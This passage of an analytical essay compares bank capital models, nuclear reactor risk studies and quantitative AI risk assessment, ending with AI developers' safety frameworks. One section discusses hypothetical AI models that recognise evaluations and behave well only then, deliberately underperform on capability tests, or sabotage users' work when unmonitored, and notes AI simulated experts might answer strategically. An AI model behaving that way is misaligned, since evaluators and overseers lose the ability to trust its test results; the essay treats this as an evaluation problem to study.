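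Competition can also bias the recorded estimates, even when every bank estimates honestly. Suppose three banks assess a borrower whose true default probability is 1%, and their estimates of 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% are correct on average. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the business, so the loan register records 0.5%. Economists call this the winner's curse. Behn and colleagues accept that it may have contributed to the low estimates, though they think the high interest rates show that banks knew about the risk. It would also apply to AI if the developer that most underestimated its model's danger were the first to release it.

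Behn and colleagues found evidence against another possible explanation, that interest rates tracked risk better simply because banks could adjust them at will. Banks could not freely change a model once a supervisor had approved it, and too many manual corrections would attract attention. If this rigidity were the problem, banks with more freedom should have done better. But under the advanced version, in which banks estimate more of the inputs themselves, reported risk was lower and actual losses were higher. This comparison rests mostly on averages because the data were too limited for a more careful test.

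Colliard suggests a general way to tell honest modelling errors from strategic choices, based on the idea that honest errors should not depend on how much the bank would gain from them. If a bank's risk estimates fall when capital becomes scarcer or lending becomes more profitable, the incentive is probably affecting them. By that test, the evidence from Germany and from American syndicated loans suggests that incentives played a large part, alongside honest mistakes.

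It is less clear why supervisors missed it. They may have been too close to the banks, or may even have welcomed lower requirements because these encouraged lending. But they also examined hundreds of models one at a time and could not see the interest rates on individual loans. Behn and colleagues, who could pool every bank's loans, add that it is hard to prove an approved model is systematically wrong. So although a bank had to justify its model to get approval, in practice the supervisor then needed strong evidence to reject it.

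In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) also conclude that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that kept the fixed weights. Some of that extra lending may have been useful, and the study does not weigh it against the greater danger of bank failures.

### Penalties for models that fail

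One way to discourage banks from underestimating risk is to penalize them when losses exceed their forecasts. The 1996 rules did this for trading models through backtesting, which compares a model's past forecasts with what happened. A bank's capital requirement was at least three times its model's estimate. If losses exceeded the daily value at risk on five or more of the last 250 trading days, the multiplier rose in steps, reaching four at ten days. The largest penalty was therefore a third more capital, and the supervisor could also demand a better model.

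Chance makes the test imprecise even with 250 forecasts a year. Losses should exceed an accurate model's forecasts on two or three days, but there is about an 11% chance that they will do so on five or more, which incurs a penalty. If a model understates risk so badly that losses exceed its forecasts twice as often as they should, it still has about a 44% chance of avoiding a penalty.

Sizova collected data on 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019 and found the penalties too weak. Banks that had understated their risk more often in the past were less likely to report a switch to a more cautious model. After the United States changed its trading rules in 2013 to capture risk better, American banks reported 35% less risk and understated it 50% more. Sizova warns that Basel III, the set of reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, will worsen the problem because it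 halves the extra capital charge. But Basel III also halves the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest penalty is still a third of the starting amount. Sizova's data also suggest that better supervision would help.

Backtesting works much less well for loans. A trading model makes a new forecast every day, while a credit model usually forecasts a whole year and may cover few defaults. Rare, extreme losses pose a deeper problem, according to Colliard, because two models may agree about ordinary years and differ only about disasters. The supervisor then can't tell which is right until a disaster happens, and by that time the bank that chose the optimistic model may have failed and be unable to pay a penalty. Colliard's model suggests making capital requirements depend less on the bank's own estimate when the supervisor can't penalize the bank. The same difficulty would arise if only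 a catastrophe revealed that an AI developer's estimate was wrong.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

The leverage ratio, another part of Basel III, doesn't use risk estimates. It requires capital worth at least 3% of a bank's total exposure. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of mortgages and its model gives them an average risk weight of 10%. The risk-based rule would require 8% of €10 billion, or €0.8 billion. The leverage ratio would require €3 billion, whatever risk weight the model gives them. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, a 2016 opinion piece, defends the ratio as a check on the models because it sets the capital requirement when too many assets get low weights.

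Because a leverage ratio treats a government bond like a risky loan, a bank at its limit may prefer the loan, which pays more. Colliard describes a less obvious side effect. The ratio mainly restricts banks with safe assets, and when they lend less, interest rates rise. Lending then becomes more profitable, which gives riskier banks that are not at the limit a stronger reason to choose optimistic models so that they can lend more. This theoretical result assumes that banks choose their models strategically. Colliard accepts that a leverage ratio may help if the main problem is honest error.

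The rules the Basel Committee completed in 2017 also restrict banks' use of models. Banks can't use the advanced version for loans to other banks or to very large companies, which default too rarely to give much data. For most loans, they must also use a default probability of at least 0.05%. That minimum would have changed little in Germany, where the average estimate for the group that looked safest was already 0.06%, while the group's actual default rate was 0.53%.

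The output floor limits the total saving instead. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the regulator's standard weights. The total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard figure. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the models give €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion. Once the bank is at the floor, lower model estimates don't reduce its requirement any further.

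Banks object that a more honest or careful bank gains nothing either. A bank might lend only to people with large deposits and secure jobs, and its losses might really be half what the standard weights imply. The floor would still make it hold capital against risks it doesn't have. It could switch to riskier borrowers within the same standard category, charge them more and hold the same capital, which is the problem Basel II was meant to solve. GlobalCapital adds that a high enough floor would leave banks little reason to maintain good models. It also says differences of opinion between banks are healthy, because a single official view of risk could lead them all into the same mistake.

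The objection is right in principle, but its force depends on how many of the loans that banks rate as low-risk really are. The German figures suggest that many were not. Under the fixed weight for company loans, the requirement was 8% of the unsecured amount, and a floor of 72.5% of that is 5.8%. The banks' estimates implied only 1.9% for the safest-looking group, while actual defaults implied 6.1%. The comparison is rough, because the real floor applies to a bank's whole balance sheet rather than to each loan, but for these loans the floor would have been much closer to the right requirement than the banks' models were. Mortgages or loans in another country might give a different result. A minimum requirement for AI developers would raise the same question of how often their low risk estimates are accurate.

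### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The European Union is phasing in the output floor. Under a law passed in 2024, the floor began at 50% in 2025, stands at 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, banks may use a reduced standard weight of 65% for companies without a credit rating if they estimate the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5%. This relief protects lending to sound companies that have never paid for a rating. It also lets banks' own estimates back into the calculation meant to limit them, for the kind of borrower whose risk German banks had understated most.

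The United States has had a stricter floor in one respect, because since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 the largest banks have had to meet the standard requirement even if their models give a lower one. In 2023 American regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk altogether. Banks fought the proposal, partly with estimates of its cost to borrowers. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the 2023 proposal would have raised the main capital requirement by an estimated 16% for the banks it covered. A revised plan in 2024 reduced the increase to 9% for the largest international banks.

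In March 2026 three regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued new ones, as the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) reports. In June large banks were still pressing for changes. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, welcomes the new version because it would improve banks' return on mortgages and bring them back to a market they had neglected. This repeats the objection about low-risk lending, which seems to have influenced the rules. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision, told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly, but gave no date.

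Regulators have already loosened the American leverage ratio for the largest banks. In October, Bowman said banks were using the extra room to hold more US government debt (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). That supports the complaint that the old ratio discouraged banks from holding safe assets. But the looser ratio also gives less protection if the risk weights are wrong.

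The Federal Reserve also checks banks with its own models. In its yearly stress test, it estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses that estimate to set part of the bank's capital requirement. Banks had long complained that they could not examine those models. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to ask for public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) says the changes will make the test more transparent and the requirements less volatile.

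Publishing the models should help outsiders find mistakes, but it will also help banks find assets whose risk the models understate and buy more of them. For this reason, Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, although they expect such models to be less biased than the banks' own. Any measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold gives the bank a reason to change its behaviour until the measure stops working well.

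### When the regulator's numbers are the weak ones

Financial firms can also weaken a rule by attacking the regulator's estimate. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets, adopted a rule to help shareholders replace company directors. The rule would have let investors who had held at least 3% of a company's voting shares for three years put their own candidates in the voting materials the company sends to all shareholders. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued.

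An appeals court struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The law required the SEC to consider a rule's effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation, but did not explicitly require it to put costs and benefits in dollars. The judges still faulted the SEC for neither estimating what companies would spend to oppose shareholders' candidates nor explaining why it couldn't. They also thought it had relied on weak studies to show that electing these candidates improves a company's performance, and had given too little weight to studies that found the opposite.

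Some of these criticisms were reasonable, since an agency should deal with evidence against its rule, and companies had given the SEC figures for the cost of contested elections. But the court demanded a good deal of evidence about the effects of a right that few shareholders had ever had. The SEC did not appeal, and it later told its staff to do more economic analysis for new rules. The same kind of uncertainty that defeated the SEC's rule had led supervisors in Germany to let banks keep using approved models, because it was hard to prove the models wrong.

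John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, argued in a 2015 *Yale Law Journal* article that courts should not demand quantified cost-benefit analysis of financial rules. He examined six, including Basel III's higher capital requirements, and concluded that nobody could yet produce a precise and reliable analysis of any of them. Past data are a poor guide because finance affects the whole economy and people in finance change their behaviour in response to new rules. To value higher capital requirements, for example, an economist has to estimate how much less often banking crises would happen and how much each would have cost, and small changes in those estimates can reverse the result. Coates calls much of this work "guesstimation" and warns that it can disguise a policy choice as a calculation.

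Coates objects to making a rule's survival in court depend on a complete set of figures, but not to agencies weighing costs and benefits or putting numbers on the effects they can measure. Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl disagree. They argue that finance suits cost-benefit analysis unusually well, because its costs and benefits are mostly sums of money and the data are plentiful. That is persuasive for a rule about trading fees, which agencies can study using millions of transactions. But Coates's argument is stronger for rules meant to prevent rare crises, because there have been too few crises to show how much a given amount of capital reduces the risk.

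## Can rare AI catastrophes be estimated well enough to guide decisions?

A bank with 10,000 loans and an estimated default rate of 1% expects about 100 defaults a year. If 300 default, the supervisor soon knows something is wrong. Nobody can check an AI developer's estimate of a rare catastrophe this way, because many years without one are likely even if the estimate is far too low. Nuclear engineers faced this problem first and dealt with it by estimating the chance of each smaller failure that could lead to a disaster.

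### Multiplying failures in a reactor

In a 1957 report, the US government described the enormous damage that a worst-case reactor accident could do, but it had no way to calculate how likely one was. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes an earlier attempt to calculate the likelihood of an accident by General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford. Neither the company's statisticians nor its engineers understood both statistics and the reactors, and together they could not think of every way a reactor could fail.

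In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission tried again, hiring a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one of the commission's advisers wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, published the final study in 1975.

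Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate the probability of many of the steps even if no reactor has melted down.

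Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then leaks one time in ten. Multiplying these gives a 1 in a million chance per year of a large radioactive release by that path. Adding up the chances for all the paths gives the total risk.

Multiplying the failure probabilities gives the wrong answer if one cause can produce several failures. Suppose the emergency cooling has two pumps, each of which fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire in shared cables, both fail about one time in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an analyst who overlooked it here would underestimate the chance of losing both pumps by a factor of about ten.

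Three years later, the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found that Rasmussen's team had treated common-cause failures inadequately, relied on thin data and sometimes used the wrong statistical methods. The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, because other errors, such as giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, overstated the risk. But they were sure that the error ranges were "greatly understated". In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Harold Lewis, who chaired the expert review group, agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

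The industry conceded much of this in its reply. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study against the charge of optimism, concluding that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high. But it also found that the study's error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues also called the study "inscrutable", because readers could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish, and complained that people had misused it to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part that most politicians and members of the public had read. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further than the other reviewers and doubted that the method could give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than operating experience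 alone could show.

### What the method found, and where it decided too much

The reviewers nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a good deal to the total risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. Six months after their report, a routine fault at the Three Mile Island plant, a stuck valve that let coolant escape and a series of operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown. The study had identified these kinds of failure as important, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

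The NRC later made the method a regular part of its work. Plant owners now do many of the calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that the NRC required these calculations without setting minimum standards for them, and that the owners considered only damage to the reactor core and left out the used fuel stored in pools nearby. The group argued that both gaps made the results too optimistic.

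After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the low estimated probability of severe accidents helped to defeat a proposed safeguard for American reactors. NRC staff wanted 31 reactors with containment designs similar to Fukushima's to install filters on their emergency vents, so that operators could release pressure while releasing less radioactive material. Several European countries already required such filters. The staff's cost-benefit analysis did not support the filters on the quantified effects alone, largely because severe accidents seemed so unlikely. The staff recommended them anyway in 2012, arguing that the figures left out the value of a strong last line of defence. The commissioners ordered better vents but not filters, and in 2015 they abandoned work on a rule that might have required them.

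The result in such a case depends heavily on the probability, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a filter costs $15 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage in an accident that has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening each year. Over 20 years it prevents $4 million of damage on average, so it fails the test. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, it prevents $20 million on average and passes. An estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of five when an accident has hardly ever happened.

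### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Error ranges usually reflect doubts about the inputs to a calculation. They rarely allow for the possibility that the calculation as a whole rests on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks this possibility can matter more than everything else. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion has really given the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

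P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The possible flaw alone adds a risk of 1% of 1 in 100, or 1 in 10,000, which makes the overall risk about a hundred times the developer's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave 1 in a billion would barely change the overall risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

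A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that a mistake could kill someone.

Ord and colleagues also note that a risk estimate can fail in its theory, in the model built from that theory or in its arithmetic. If the theory and the arithmetic are each 99.9% likely to be sound and the model is 99% likely to be, there is a 1.2% chance that at least one of them is flawed. An astronomer estimating the risk of an asteroid impact can rely on well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an advanced AI system will behave or how people will misuse it, so the chance of a flaw in an AI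 risk estimate is probably higher.

The other assumption, a 1 in 100 risk if the argument is flawed, is harder to defend. If that risk were only 1 in 10,000, the overall risk would be about 2 in a million. A regulator therefore cannot use the formula to find the true risk, but the formula shows that a developer has to defend two further claims, about how reliable its reasoning is and what would happen if that reasoning failed.

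An unknown flaw could just as easily make an estimate of 40% too high as too low, but if the estimate is 1 in a million, the true risk could be far higher and only slightly lower. Although no argument is certain, Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument can help support a low estimate. If two such arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in 10,000, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 2 in a million. But two AI developers' arguments may not be independent, because developers that use the same tests and consult the same experts may make the same mistake.

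### Building an AI estimate from its parts

SaferAI has adapted nuclear risk assessment for AI using Murray and colleagues' method, which multiplies frequency, probability and harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

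They start with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group extorting a small company with ransomware. They use incident data and expert review to estimate four factors for a world without AI: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They break the chance of success into steps, such as entering the network and gaining control of more of it.

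Then they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete certain tasks in two standard cybersecurity tests. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines their answers into a range for yearly damage.

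If 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $200,000 in damage, the yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raises all four factors by half, the damage rises to about $101 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so experts who overestimate every factor by half will produce a total about five times too high.

Collecting estimates from experts is slow and labor-intensive. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so the experts covered only the one about ransomware and small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

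The AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to lower it in the other two. The apparent decreases occurred partly because the simulated experts gave much narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which removed some of the worst outcomes from the average.

Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for how much AI increased the total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also disagreed among themselves, and one put the number of attackers with AI at a third of the figure without AI, apparently after overlooking that figure.

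The models assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't improve, which makes the results too high. Other simplifications make them too low: the models leave out entirely new kinds of attack and don't model rare, extremely damaging attacks separately. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions directly on the figures without further validation.

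In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues trade some precision for wider coverage. Their method traces how an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to the outside world could each lead to harm. It also works back from possible harms to the features of the system that could cause them. To estimate likelihood, they suggest multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Assessors choose from broad bands instead of giving exact figures.

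Wide probability ranges reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they can be too wide to settle a decision. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a capability exists, and the chances of misuse and of resulting harm are each between 0.3% and 3%. The overall probability of harm is then between about 1 in 120,000 and about 1 in 1,200. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a developer could use this assessment to argue that the risk is below the limit, and its critics could use it to argue that the risk is above it.

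### What forecasters expect

Forecasting surveys skip the intermediate steps and ask people how likely the final outcome is. Forecasters can then consider things that a model leaves out, such as how governments would react to a first serious attack, but it is harder to see why they disagree with each other.

Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

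The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves between now and 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A regulator that accepted these figures would still have to decide which column applied. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a disaster on this scale occurred.

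Another large survey produced much more alarming figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical safeguards, they still put all 24 above 5%.

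Much of the gap comes from definitions. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths, $100 billion of losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. They also reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reported medians. But definitions may not explain everything. LEAP's experts gave a one in four chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031 if it happened at all. With their 62%, that implies roughly a 15% chance by then of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from any kind of AI. Saeri's panel gave a higher probability of worse harm, from one kind of AI risk, in slightly less time.

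Saeri and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 16.9% to 26.4% for their highest figure. The range shows how precisely they measured their panel's average opinion, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. They say that the figures represent expert belief, not tested frequencies. A developer that quoted the range as if it were the uncertainty in the risk would repeat the mistake that Lewis found in the reactor study.

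### Checking an estimate without a catastrophe

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that validation is among the least developed parts of the field. Nobody can show that a model predicts catastrophes correctly until some have happened, and the model is meant to help prevent them.

Researchers can check some parts of a risk estimate against real events. Cyberattacks are common, so researchers can compare a ransomware model's predictions with actual attacks. But victims often conceal attacks, sources disagree about the damage, and records rarely show whether the attacker used AI. Measuring what AI adds will also get harder as more attackers use it, because there will be fewer attacks without AI for comparison.

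People can soon check one of the LEAP forecasts. The median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. The actual figure will provide some evidence of how well these experts forecast ordinary crime, but much less of how well they forecast catastrophes, just as a bank can learn little from ordinary years about how well its model predicts disasters.

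Analysts can also test a model by changing its inputs. If doubling the number of attackers hardly changes the result, an error in that number doesn't matter much. But nobody should rely on a conclusion that a small change in a guess would reverse. These tests show which inputs strongly affect the result, but a model can still be wrong even if its results barely change.

The assumption that inputs are independent is especially doubtful. Jackson and colleagues note that most AI risk models treat their inputs as unrelated, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, which is another case of the common-cause problem. Modelling the connections would help, but five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45, and there is rarely enough data to estimate the connection for every pair.

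### Tests that a model can recognise

A risk estimate for an AI system usually depends on tests of what the system can do and how it behaves. Unlike a reactor part, an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. Experts at the workshop listed this among their concerns about using test results in risk models.

Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage its users' work when there was no sign of monitoring. They run a set of tests that would catch such a model 95% of the time and that a safe model would always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6%.

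Now suppose a dangerous model had a 90% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout. A pass would then reduce the reviewers' estimate only from 10% to about 9%. Running many more tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognised one would probably recognise the others.

The same problem affects tests of ability, because a low score in virology could reflect either limited knowledge or deliberate underperformance. If a model recognises a test, the developer can't treat good behaviour in it as strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything, since a safe model may recognise tests too. More realistic tests reduce the problem, as does evidence from actual use, though that evidence is available only after people have started using the model.

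Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI models as simulated experts is circular, because the models are asked to estimate the risk from systems like themselves. They warn that more capable models might give biased or even strategic answers.

### Which decisions the numbers can support

Risk estimates are most defensible when used to compare safeguards, because many errors affect both sides equally. Suppose one safeguard would halve the number of successful attacks and another would reduce the number of attackers by a tenth. If attacks cause $20 million of damage a year, the first saves $10 million and the second $2 million. If the true damage is $200 million, the first saves $100 million and the second $20 million, so the first is still better.

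The ranking fails if the model is wrong about the safeguard itself, for example because attackers can easily get around it. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest building several models on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, the ranking deserves some trust.

It is harder to judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost because, as with the reactor filters, the answer can depend on the total risk. Murray and colleagues' two groups of experts could differ more than tenfold in their estimates of how much AI adds to that risk. An estimate this uncertain can support a cheap safeguard whose benefits would exceed its cost under any plausible figure, but it can't settle cases where the costs and benefits are close.

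The models can also help developers and regulators decide what to investigate next. If attackers fail mostly at one step, defenders have a reason to watch for AI systems that make that step easier. The reactor study was most useful in this way, and this didn't require an accurate estimate of the total risk.

Using a total to show that a system is safe enough is much harder to justify. Jackson and colleagues observe that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a few scenarios out of a great many. Adding the missing scenarios could push a total that is below a limit over it, but couldn't bring a total that is already over the limit back down. A high total is therefore better evidence of danger than a low total is of safety, provided that the analysts haven't overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included, for example by leaving out safeguards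 and better defences.

A low estimate is more convincing when it doesn't depend on a long chain of guesses. Suppose outside specialists spend months training a small model in biology and it still can't follow a basic laboratory procedure. The model is unlikely to help anyone make a virus, however many people might want to. If a model can do the work, and its developer argues that the risk is low because attackers are few and the filters are strong, the developer has to defend every number in the estimate and account for the chance that its reasoning is wrong.

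## How AI developers use their own risk assessments

AI developers have rarely quantified the total risk of a catastrophe from their models. They usually publish capability thresholds, describe their safeguards and rate the remaining risk in words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also explains in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. A developer can generally release a model without a regulator's approval, so the decision often depends on the company's own assessment.

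### Why Anthropic dropped its absolute limit

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, explains the main change. The company had previously committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It now commits only to measures it expects to be able to take regardless of what other developers do, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

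Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

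Any developer can argue that withdrawing from the market would raise total risk because a less careful rival would take its customers, and this can be true. Suppose a careful developer's model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careless rival would add 5 in 10,000 by serving the same customers. If the careful developer withdraws and the rival takes all of its customers, the total risk rises by 4 in 10,000. If the rival takes only a tenth of them, the total risk falls by 0.5 in 10,000. The conclusion therefore depends on a forecast of what rivals and customers would do, and the developer making that forecast earns money if it stays in the market.

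The old commitment was also less absolute than Anthropic's summary suggests. A footnote in the previous version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic made this exception the basis of the rewritten policy.

The two lists differ greatly for some dangers. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security strong enough to resist well-funded attackers, but it does not promise to meet that standard itself. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to send policymakers its recommendations.

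### Who decides whether the benefits justify the risk

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its experts estimate the absolute risk that remains from each danger after safeguards, and other employees look for weaknesses in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The report must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

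The company must meet further conditions if it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, but justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, by comparing itself with its competitors. It must describe those competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board's members, must both explicitly approve the report.

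These rules address part of the problem described earlier, that several developers can each truthfully report a marginal risk near zero. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. But unlike British nuclear regulators, it has not set a general level of risk that no benefit could justify. In most cases, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success, weighs the risks against the benefits.

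Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see the unredacted report, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. These measures make it harder to hide evidence, but they don't let anyone outside management overrule a judgement that the benefits are large enough.

### What happens when a competitor is less careful

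In its July policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

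A single competitor with poor safeguards can release Anthropic from both of its commitments to delay. Suppose four companies have highly capable models, one of them has poor safeguards, and Anthropic isn't clearly ahead. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic lacks a clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because it requires strong evidence about all of the competitors. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover, but it has not promised to.

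Other developers have written similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce publicly that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is softer, describing its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry that would protect society only if all relevant organizations adopted similar ones.

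Meta's 2025 framework set its threshold for the most serious level of risk by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, a Meta model with the same ability would arguably not uniquely enable it. Meta might then never need to relax a safeguard, because the safeguard might never apply.

OpenAI's conditions are the easiest for outsiders to check, since the company has to announce the change. But OpenAI still judges for itself whether the total risk would rise. If two developers each kept their safeguards slightly more protective than the other's previous ones, both could honestly follow such a clause. But if a third developer released a model with almost no safeguards, both could weaken theirs substantially and still be more protective than the third.

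### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's models up to 15 July. It deals with the dangers of misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The most formal part is about misalignment, which roughly means that a model is pursuing or hiding something that a fully informed, reasonable person would object to. The most important models in that part are Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2.

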